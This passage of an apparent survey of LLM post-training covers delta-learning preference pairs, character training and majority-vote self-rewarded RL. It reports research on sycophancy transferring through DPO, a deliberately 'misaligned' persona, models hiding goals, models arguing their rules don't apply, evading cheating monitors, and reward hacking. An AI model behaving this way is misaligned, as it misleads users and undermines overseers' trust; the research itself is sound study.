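Geng and colleagues varied the gap by using all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Tülu's results improved as the average rating gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve, which helps explain the tie.

Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72B model's responses over those of the 32B or 14B model. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses. Since both were much better than Tülu's own, training may have suppressed good behaviour. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model helped less than expected from the gap between them and the rejected responses, so the quality of the chosen response still matters when it falls far below the student's.

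A wider gap between the two models may help more on subjects outside the training data. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on maths problems. The rejected solutions always came from a 3-billion-parameter model, while the model that wrote the chosen solutions ranged from 4 to 49 billion parameters. Using a stronger model for the chosen solutions made little difference to maths scores but steadily improved results in science and coding.

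In the same study, pairs from a 7B and a 3B model worked about as well as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 with verified answers. SFT on the 7B model's solutions made the student worse, as the hypothesis predicts.

Another of the study's results is harder to reconcile with it. Lee and colleagues sorted one model's solutions by whether the final answer was correct, and trained on all four combinations of right and wrong answers as the chosen and rejected solutions. Every combination, including the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones, raised the maths average from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the answer. But a chosen solution with a wrong answer need not have better reasoning than the rejected one, so part of the gain may come from running DPO on such solutions, regardless of which one is labelled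 as preferred.

### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a vector that sorts inputs into two classes. A model's accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between its vector and the true one, $\theta^*$. The student trains toward the labels of a teacher $\theta_c$ and away from those of a weaker teacher $\theta_r$. On average, each step moves it in the direction

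$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The part of this step that points toward the truth is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however bad both are. The step also carries the teachers' errors, so the student improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle > 0$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the student's cosine, $e_0$ is the part of its vector (scaled to length 1) perpendicular to the truth, and $e_\Delta$ is the corresponding part of the step. The last term does harm when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. Random errors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so this term is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

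The theorem guarantees a gain, but not necessarily a large one. If all the errors in this example are unrelated, stopping at the best point raises the student's accuracy to only about 80.2%. Training for too long eventually lowers it to 57%, below either teacher's accuracy, because the step contains much more error than correct signal.

The proof assumes that the inputs follow a symmetric normal distribution and that a linear rule classifies them perfectly, and it uses a simpler loss than DPO's. The claim about most teacher pairs also assumes that the teachers' errors are random. But two language models from one family may differ in consistent ways unrelated to quality, and the trained model will learn those differences too.

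### Delta learning in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* adopts the recipe with a much wider gap between the two models, using Qwen3 32B for the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected ones. It reports that the reasoning version averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before this stage. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9, so the contrast helped even though imitating the chosen responses did not. But Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2, well above the student, so this doesn't show that weak responses are enough.

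For the version that answers without reasoning first, the developers compared several sources of pairs on nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Judged pairs from the previous Olmo generation | 55.5 |
| Pairs from newer models, judged by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added and the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta learning | 57.6 |
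| Delta learning and the improved judged pairs | 60.4 |

Newer models and a better judge brought no gain at first, probably because nearly all the responses were good. Making the rejected responses worse did lead to gains, which supports the emphasis on contrast. Adding the judged pairs to the delta pairs gained another 2.8 points, but about two thirds of that came from one benchmark, BigBench-Hard. Results on some tests peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so more data didn't always help.

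### Differences other than quality

Labels based on size, like RLCD's labels, also reward unintended differences between the two sources. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derived how well a single feature of style predicts such labels. If the chosen model shows the feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, the accuracy is

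$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. With many models and a judge, bullet points sometimes appear in the chosen response and sometimes in the rejected one, so they predict the label less well.

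Delta learning did badly in experiments by Curci and colleagues. They took a preference dataset in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, and rewrote the responses with two models at a time. The original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the two-model datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Other student models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also gained less from the two-model datasets.

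Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, so length often indicated which response was the chosen one. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average, which may partly explain their better results. But length can't be the whole explanation, because pairs from OLMo 2 models had almost no length bias and also gave poor results. For one of those pairings, a simple classifier using only formatting could still separate chosen from rejected maths answers fairly well, and for another pairing it separated them perfectly.

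This shows that the policy could have learned style instead of quality, but not that it did. To test this, Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models, which they ranked in three tiers by benchmark results instead of using a judge. Three of the four students improved on the two-model average. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.00 points instead of 0.82. That was still well below the gain from the judged data, so variety accounts for only part of the difference.

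An unwanted trait can transfer in the same way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%. Training on the delta pairs alone raised it to 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%. The judged pairs alone had less than half the effect of the full dataset.

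The cause seems to be that Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 pairings of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the student gave in. This fits the result for RLCD's labels, where the ideal reward is also the logarithm of a ratio between two sources.

Reading the data would not have revealed the problem, because only 11 conversations in the whole dataset contained a factual correction from the user, and none showed the model giving up a correct answer. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not help. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing two models with similar rates of sycophancy, or using a judge with a large pool of models. They tested only students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions.

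Geng and colleagues had seen a similar effect in safety tests. Qwen 2.5 3B is worse than the 1.5B model at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training (57.6 against 71.1). Training Tülu on their pairs lowered its score from 90.1 to 74.7, while training it on the original preference data lowered it to 79.1.

### Choosing which pairs to train on

If some pairs are more useful for training than others, a developer could keep only the best. In the reasoning experiments, Lee and colleagues had a judge rate each solution and kept the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps between ratings. Training on these worked about as well as training on all 16,500, but 5,000 random pairs might have done as well. G-Zero's developers had instead kept the pairs with a small δ, so researchers disagree about which end of the range to prefer.

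*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing response pairs in a related setting, where models of up to 7 billion parameters wrote new responses throughout DPO training and a judge labelled the selected pairs. One strategy chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward. It brought no consistent gain over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per training cycle.

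The careful strategy did help one model, Gemma-2B, on harmlessness. With random pairs and one of the judges, it lost 9.6 points on general benchmarks, mainly because some runs collapsed, but it lost almost nothing with selected pairs. With a weak judge, some policies won over 90% of comparisons while their benchmark scores fell by more than 10 points, so a judge's win rates can be misleading. Oh and colleagues tried only one selection strategy, and both responses in each pair came from the same model, so the result may not carry over to delta pairs.

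Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, obtained better results by choosing all the pairs before training. They assume that responses are cheap and labels expensive, and ask how to spend a budget of $n$ labels. They prove that DPO's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\right)$$

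and that, on average, no other method can do better by more than a constant factor. The matrix $I$ measures how strongly each of the model's parameters affects its output, $\Sigma_D$ measures how much the selected comparisons reveal about each parameter, and $\dagger$ denotes a generalised inverse. Suppose two parameters matter equally and each comparison informs only one of them. An even split of the labels gives a trace of $1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4$, while a 90–10 split gives $1/0.9 + 1/0.1 \approx 11.1$ and needs almost three times as many labels for the same guarantee.

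Pairs chosen by this criterion worked better than arbitrary pairs for training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and for training Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data. Both models are old and small, so selecting pairs may help them more than it would help the models Oh and colleagues used. The theory also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that mistakes are random. Labels based on model size break this assumption whenever the larger model has a consistent fault, and Han and colleagues' criterion would not detect the fault.

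## Character training with and without a constitution

The delta pairs used for Olmo 3 unintentionally made the model more likely to give in to users. Character training deliberately shapes a model's personality, values and way of answering by changing its weights, so that no prompt has to describe the character. Anthropic and OpenAI do this but have not published full details. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) provided the first open implementation. In mid-2026, Lambert, a co-author of the paper, described character training as still largely unexplored in public research.

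In Constitutional AI, a judge applies written principles to finished responses. Open Character Training instead puts the constitution in the prompt of the model that writes the preferred response, so it doesn't need a judge to rank each pair.

### Pairs from a teacher in character

Maiya and colleagues wrote a constitution by hand for each of 11 personas. Each constitution is a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Most of the personas concern style, such as the sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones. Three concern values: "flourishing" puts the good of humanity first, "loving" cares for all living beings, and "misaligned" hides harm in plausible advice.

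The students were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answered each prompt with the constitution in its system prompt, and the student answered the same prompt without the constitution. DPO then trained the student on these pairs, with the teacher's answer as the chosen response and the student's as the rejected one. The training data left out the teacher's system prompt and reasoning. Maiya and colleagues added a KL penalty and a small SFT loss on the chosen response. The SFT loss counteracts DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both responses.

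The two responses differ in more than character, because different models wrote them. As with RLCD, the ideal score of a response $y$ is the logarithm of a ratio between its two sources, and here it splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p_T(y \mid C)}{p_S(y)} = \log\frac{p_T(y \mid C)}{p_T(y)} + \log\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher, $p_S$ the student and $C$ the constitution. The first part measures how the constitution changes the teacher's writing. The second measures how the two models differ without the constitution, as in delta learning. If the teacher always uses more headings than the student, DPO trains the student to use more headings as well as to be sarcastic. Using the student as its own teacher would remove the second part.

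### The student writes about itself

In the second stage, the student from the first stage generates its own training text. It responds 1,000 times to each of ten self-reflection prompts, such as a request to write a diary entry about its values or a letter to an earlier version of itself. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. Half of these leave the topic open, and half invite the model to reflect on itself. SFT on all 12,000 transcripts completes the training.

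Maiya and colleagues intended this stage to teach details of the character that the constitution leaves out. In one biography, the nonchalant Llama wrote that the first letters of its name stood for "Low-key Language". However, the constitution was still in the prompt when the model wrote these texts, and many of them restate it. Training then removes the constitution from the prompt, so the stage is largely a form of context distillation.

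| Part of the data | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| Constitutions and requests for self-reflection | People |
| Prompts for the first stage | An existing dataset, people and Llama 3.3 70B |
| Chosen responses | The teacher, with the constitution |
| Rejected responses | The student, without the constitution |
| Reflections and conversations | The student after the first stage, with the constitution |

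### Measuring a change of character

A model's description of its own personality is a poor guide to how it comes across, so Maiya and colleagues measured which traits it chose to express. They named two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary user's request, and a judge guessed from the answer which trait it had chosen. From 25,000 choices among about 150 traits, they calculated an Elo score for each.

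Training raised the scores of the desired traits and lowered those of opposing ones, although the constitutions describe only desired behaviour. The three models also became more alike. The average rank correlation between their trait scores rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Some of this similarity may come from GLM's general style, since GLM taught all three models. GLM was also the judge, which makes the measure somewhat circular.

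### Attempts to break the character

To test how robust the models' characters were, Maiya and colleagues added instructions such as "Respond naturally only" to 500 prompts. They trained a small classifier to identify which of the 11 personas a response came from. They compared character training with a system prompt containing the constitution, and with activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activations in a fixed direction during generation.

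The system prompts often failed, and the models went back to sounding like ordinary assistants. Steering held up well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Character training did best on average, and the second stage improved on the first. The test puts system prompts at a disadvantage because an instruction to ignore earlier directions about style directly contradicts them. Some of the added instructions are also reasonable requests, so a model that responds sarcastically when a user asks for a neutral tone is failing to follow instructions.

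In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and would be about 0.09 for random guesses. It also shows how often GLM, again the judge, rated the fully trained model's responses more coherent than each alternative's.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
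|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after the first stage | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than with a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than with steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than after the first stage | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

### General abilities

Maiya and colleagues tested three personas on five benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, and reported that only the misaligned persona notably lowered the scores. The table shows the average of the five scores.

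| Model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.3 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | 56.0 | 56.6 | 51.5 |

The misaligned persona's losses may be intentional, because its constitution calls for subtly misleading answers. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, also fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one. The averages hide this drop because a rise of more than ten points on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, offset it. All five benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to given answers, so they don't show whether a model in character can still write a correct proof or working code.

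### Refusals in the model's own words

The first stage of Open Character Training trains the student on another model's text, and the second trains it on text it generated itself. The source of the text can matter. In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili refused too often and forgot other abilities after DPO on human-written refusals, but not after DPO on refusals it had generated under a system prompt.

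The developers blame the low probability that the model gave to the human text. The gradient shows why improbable text causes larger changes. If the model gives a token probability $p$ and $z$ is the raw score behind that probability, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

Training raises a token's score by 0.1 units if the token has a probability of 90%, and by 0.95 units if it has a probability of 5%. At the start of training, DPO multiplies both increases by the same constant.

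Suppose a refusal has 40 tokens, and the training push on each token is one minus its probability without the system prompt. If the model wrote the refusal itself, perhaps only the first three tokens are improbable, at 5% each, and the other 37 follow naturally at 90%. The pushes add up to about 6.6, and over 40% of that falls on the three tokens that begin the refusal. If a person wrote the refusal and every token has a probability of 30%, the total is 28. Most of that push trains the model to imitate the person's wording, which can disturb weights that the model needs for other tasks.

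This explanation is plausible, but the developers give no figures for the comparison, and the refusals also differed in content. When the request was for help making a computer virus, the human refusal only apologised and invited another question. The model's own refusal explained what viruses do, said that spreading them is illegal, and suggested ways to protect a computer. Because a stock apology fits any request, training on it could by itself teach a model to refuse too much. Comparing equally specific refusals from both sources would separate the two explanations.

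Open Character Training similarly leaves unclear why its second stage made responses more coherent. Training on the model's own text might explain the improvement, but so might the extra data, since the stage added about 8 million tokens. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the source of that data in future work.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained the student only on responses it wrote itself, without a constitution. A frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its prompt, provided the target probabilities for each token. For all four models tested, the trained students' average score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original.

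Training a model on its own text may not always be safer than training it on another model's. *A list of research directions in character training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a model that behaves well only to protect hidden goals. Training this model on its own good behaviour could strengthen the link between those goals and that behaviour, whereas training it on another model's text might weaken the link. No experiment has yet tested this idea.

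### From chat to other tasks

Character training would matter more for safety if it changed what a model does as well as how it talks. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, tested the models released by Maiya and colleagues. In ordinary chat, the original classifier recognised the personas with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.94, close to the published results. When the same models were given tools and a task that ended with sending an email, the scores on the email text fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

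The emails still showed more character than those of models with only the first stage of training, which scored 0.18 to 0.26. Much of the character returned when the models drafted an email without the tools and their long instructions, so the tools and instructions caused most of the drop. But the classifier was trained on chat responses and may be worse at recognising a persona in an email. The test also measured only the tone of the emails, not the choice of actions.

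*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous conference submission, looked at values instead. The released Qwen models answered moral dilemmas, and a group of models judged the answers against each of the 11 constitutions. On average, training on a constitution raised the model's score on that constitution by 156 Elo points. The gain was only 15 points for the constitution about the good of humanity, possibly because Qwen already scored well on it. Training on any of the other ten constitutions, including the loving one, lowered the model's score on the humanity constitution.

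The sarcastic model also scored higher on the misaligned constitution than the misaligned model did (140 points above the original model, compared with 115). Prompting with the sarcastic constitution did not have this effect. The judges included the misaligned model itself, and the submission acknowledges that such judges may be unreliable, so the exact order of the two models means little. Still, the result suggests that training a seemingly harmless style can also change values. *Persona Cartography* offers a possible remedy. It used a modified version of the method on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and strengthened, reversed or combined traits through arithmetic on the trained weights.

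### Beliefs and decisions

A model in character may say things that it otherwise treats as false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to play historical figures, had the models state the figures' outdated beliefs, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and replied that many experts disagree. Llama 3.3 70B defended the belief 62% of the time after Open Character Training and 14% of the time after SFT on answers in character. For Qwen 3 8B, the figures were 42% and 17%.

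The trained Llama was selective, defending only 13.5% of false claims on the same topics that the historical figure would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues also measured how strongly the model's internal activations marked each statement as true, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. On Llama, Open Character Training raised the score of the outdated beliefs by 0.12, and SFT raised it by 0.05. The method therefore seems to slightly change how the model represents these beliefs internally, as well as what it says. SFT used only 300 examples per persona, so some of the difference between the methods may come from the amount of training. The models also had a description of the persona in their prompts during these tests.

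Dhoot and colleagues tested decisions directly. Their constitutions describe an agent that is moderately averse to risk, with the utility function

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

where $x$ is an amount in dollars. For this agent, a coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth about $38. It should therefore prefer a certain $40 to the coin flip, but prefer the coin flip to a certain $5. The hope is that a misaligned agent of this kind would accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion.

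The character training data contained no menus of options with numerical probabilities. The researchers trained other models directly on such menus, with SFT or DPO. They then changed the format of the decision, for example by requiring the model to act through a tool or by hiding the decision inside a larger task. The two Qwen models trained with the best constitution made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for those trained on menus. For the two Gemma models, training on menus worked as well or better. The comparison is somewhat biased towards character training, because it uses the best of twelve constitutions. Statements about identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than rules for particular situations.

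The learned trait was also less precise than the constitution. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion, and all four models became more inclined toward immediate rewards. The gambles were hypothetical, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would act with real resources.

Preference pairs made without a constitution were less effective at changing a model's working habits. *AgentHabit* (2026) describes training Gemma 4 12B with DPO to prefer records of Anthropic's Opus completing everyday tasks to Gemma's own. The similarity between the two models' habits rose only from 0.604 to 0.607. The trained model stayed very close to the original, so the training may have been too light.

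### When later training rewards the opposite

Developers often follow character training with reinforcement learning, which may reward behaviour that the character forbids. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied this conflict with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They used a different method of character training, which combined training on invented documents about the constitution with context distillation and reinforcement learning using a judge. The constitution forbade causing harm and gaming evaluations, and included arbitrary preferences, such as for certain cheeses.

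The trained models nearly always chose the right cheese. They also cheated less often than the original model on simple written tasks, but about as often on a harder test of programming with tools.

The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, compared with 60% for the character-trained models. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. Models whose constitution had no rule against harm learned the behaviour just as slowly, so that rule did not cause the delay.

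Character training did change how the models reasoned about these answers. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did so in 34% of its harmful answers. In a separate experiment, where training rewarded cheating on programming tasks, monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by the character-trained models than by the original model.

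## Self-Rewarded Training on majority answers

A maths problem usually has one correct final answer, so a model can label its own solutions by majority vote without writing scores for them, which the judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* had to do. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and Salakhutdinov, 2025) used this vote as the reward in reinforcement learning and called the method Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a closely related method from the month before, trains the same way on the test problems themselves, without access to their answers.

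### The update on one problem

For each problem, SRT samples 32 solutions, gives a reward of 1 to those that reach the most common answer and 0 to the rest, and updates the policy. The updated model's most common answers then determine the rewards on the next problems. SRT uses RLOO for the updates, which resembles GRPO but compares each solution's reward with the mean reward of the other solutions and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

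Suppose the problem is to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. The correct answer is 8. A model that wrongly includes 45², which is 2025, gets 9. In a made-up group of 16 solutions, ten give the answer 9, four give 8, one gives 7 and one gives 44. The last two columns of the table show how strongly RLOO reinforces or discourages each solution.

| Final answer | Solutions | Majority reward | Update with the majority reward | Update with the true answer |
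|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (wrong) | 10 | 1 | +0.40 | −0.27 |
| 8 (correct) | 4 | 0 | −0.67 | +0.80 |
| 7 and 44 (wrong) | 2 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.27 |

SRT makes the wrong answer, 9, more likely and discourages the four correct solutions as strongly as the two with other wrong answers. If this continues until all 16 solutions give 9, their rewards are equal and only the KL penalty still pulls the model back toward the reference model.

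If 10 of the 16 answers had been 8, the same update would have helped, because a model that solves a problem 10 times out of 16 could learn to solve it every time. SRT can therefore work when majority votes are right more often than single answers, as they were on three of the test sets that Shafayat and colleagues used.

Votes are less reliable when the model is unsure. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Very common answers were generally right and rare ones mostly wrong, but answers of middling frequency could be right or wrong. Wu, Tan and colleagues write in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the correct solution is often in the minority on complex tasks.

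### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, comparing SRT with the same training on true answers, and tested the models on other competition problems. With MATH-12K, a relatively easy training set, SRT improved the model about as much as true answers did. With past AIME competition problems as the training set, SRT did as well or better over ten passes through the data.

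On DAPO, a larger and harder set, SRT also improved the model at first, but then the model's accuracy suddenly collapsed. Training with true answers kept improving accuracy. After 1,200 steps, the SRT model answered every question with 1, surrounded by a few meaningless words. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also remained stable on MATH-12K and collapsed on DAPO, with mixed results on AIME.

A model that always answers 1 earns the highest possible reward, because all its solutions agree. A model that solves every problem correctly earns the same reward, but always answering 1 is much easier to learn because the model can ignore the question. In the example with perfect squares, training only strengthened an answer that the model already preferred. The collapse on DAPO was worse, because it also replaced correct majority answers with 1. This can happen because the model uses the same weights for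 every problem, so an update on one problem changes its answers to others.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe the milder process mathematically. The result behind DPO implies that training on one vote until the policy is optimal would multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not it is correct. Real training moves the policy only part of the way. He and colleagues prove that training converges to the initial majority answer, assuming the majority never changes, so the theorem doesn't cover a collapse in which every problem ends up with the same answer.

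Their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO showed the same rise and fall. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of solutions per problem, but nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. Sampling more solutions per problem sped up the collapse, even though it should make the vote more reliable. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer.

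### Stopping early and choosing easier problems

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, with their true answers, to decide when to stop. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets, so the small sample was enough to preserve most of the gain. Early stopping needs some labelled problems, and it can't extend the improvement beyond the peak.

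Shafayat and colleagues also tried training on only the easiest third of DAPO. In one version, they chose problems that the original model usually solved, which requires knowing the true answers. In the other, they needed no true answers because they chose the problems with the largest majorities. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and both reached accuracy comparable to that of training with true answers on all of DAPO. The 14B model also remained stable when trained on the same problems. However, the average reward quickly rose to about 0.9, leaving little to learn from, and they say that longer training could still end in collapse.

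Another remedy was to take the majority answers from the original model before training and use them as fixed labels. A model that gives the same answer to every problem is then rewarded only where that answer matches the stored label. Training became much more stable, with gains comparable to those of SRT. Shafayat and colleagues had found that SRT also improves the model's majority answers, which could in principle drive further progress, but the comparable gains from fixed labels suggest that updating the labels adds little.

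Very small training sets also prevent collapse. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO and saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistent reward hacking with 512 or more. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. This would explain why TTRL tends to be stable on tests such as AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

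One run used 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. The trained model still improved on two competition tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The labels can't have taught it correct answers, so at least some of the gains from majority training must have another source.

### Majority, confidence and entropy rewards

A majority vote needs answers that a program can compare. Other methods need no vote because they reward a solution for the model's confidence in it. He et al. compared four such rewards with majority voting, again on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO, after tuning the settings for each separately.

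| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform, on average | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token, on average | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
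| Probability | A high probability of the whole response | Very short answers |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 20-token response has a probability of 12% and a 200-token response has a probability of less than one in a billion, so rewarding probability favours short responses. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but rewards repetition, as Yoon and colleagues also found. Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't directly reward short or repetitive responses.

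These results come from one small model. *No Free Lunch* (2025) makes a broader comparison that includes self-certainty and the two entropy rewards but not majority voting.

In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) try to make the majority vote less decisive. They use the whole distribution of answers and penalise overconfident solutions and problems with little agreement. This would reduce the damage from narrow majorities, but a confident wrong majority would remain a problem for any method that relies only on the model's own answers.

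### Whether the gains depend on Qwen

Both models in the SRT experiments belong to the Qwen family, whose maths scores are unusually easy to raise. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including some that contained no information about the correct answer. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 before training was 49.4%.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
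|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority answers from the original model | 27.1 |
| Only wrong majority answers | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Training on majority answers came within two points of training on true ones, but random rewards produced almost 80% of the same gain. A large improvement on this model and test is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the votes. OLMo2-7B improved only with true answers. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models and found consistent gains for Qwen, but often none for the Llama and OLMo models.

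They later traced the effect of random rewards to the clipping in GRPO, which can reinforce whatever a model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. After training with uninformative rewards, the share of solutions containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. At those rates, a rise to 90% would add only about 8 points to overall accuracy, and using code every time would add 11.5. The rest of the 21.4-point gain must have come from greater accuracy among solutions with code, those without it, or both.

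Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model completed any problems from a newer test. Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. It improved steadily when rewarded for matching true answers, but not when rewarded at random or for matching wrong majority answers. They did not test ordinary majority voting on these problems, so the experiment does not show how well SRT works without memorised answers.

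Part of the apparent gain may also come from underestimating the starting model's performance. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much better on MATH-500 without the official chat format, and that much of the improvement from training only recovers the performance lost to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven well-known reinforcement learning papers, three of them on confidence rewards, with standard evaluations of the same models. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did in the standard evaluation.

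He and colleagues report one gain that greater consistency alone can't explain. Before training, majority voting over 1,024 answers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B an accuracy of 50.8% on AIME 2024. After TTRL on those problems, its single answers were right 68.1% of the time. If training had only made the model always give its initial majority answer, accuracy would have been about 50.8%. But the difference is about five problems, and Wu and colleagues found that this model could complete 20% of the AIME 2024 problems from memory.

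The explanation is still disputed. Chen (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reports that making a model more certain is not enough to improve it, and that uninformative rewards can help even without leaked test problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards had similar effects on Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, and the effects depended on the prompt's content. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

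The timing of the collapse also varies between models. In experiments by He and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a reasoning model built on Qwen stayed stable. Larger models tended to collapse sooner than smaller ones from the same family. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority training also gained more from training with true answers.

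### When exploration prevents collapse

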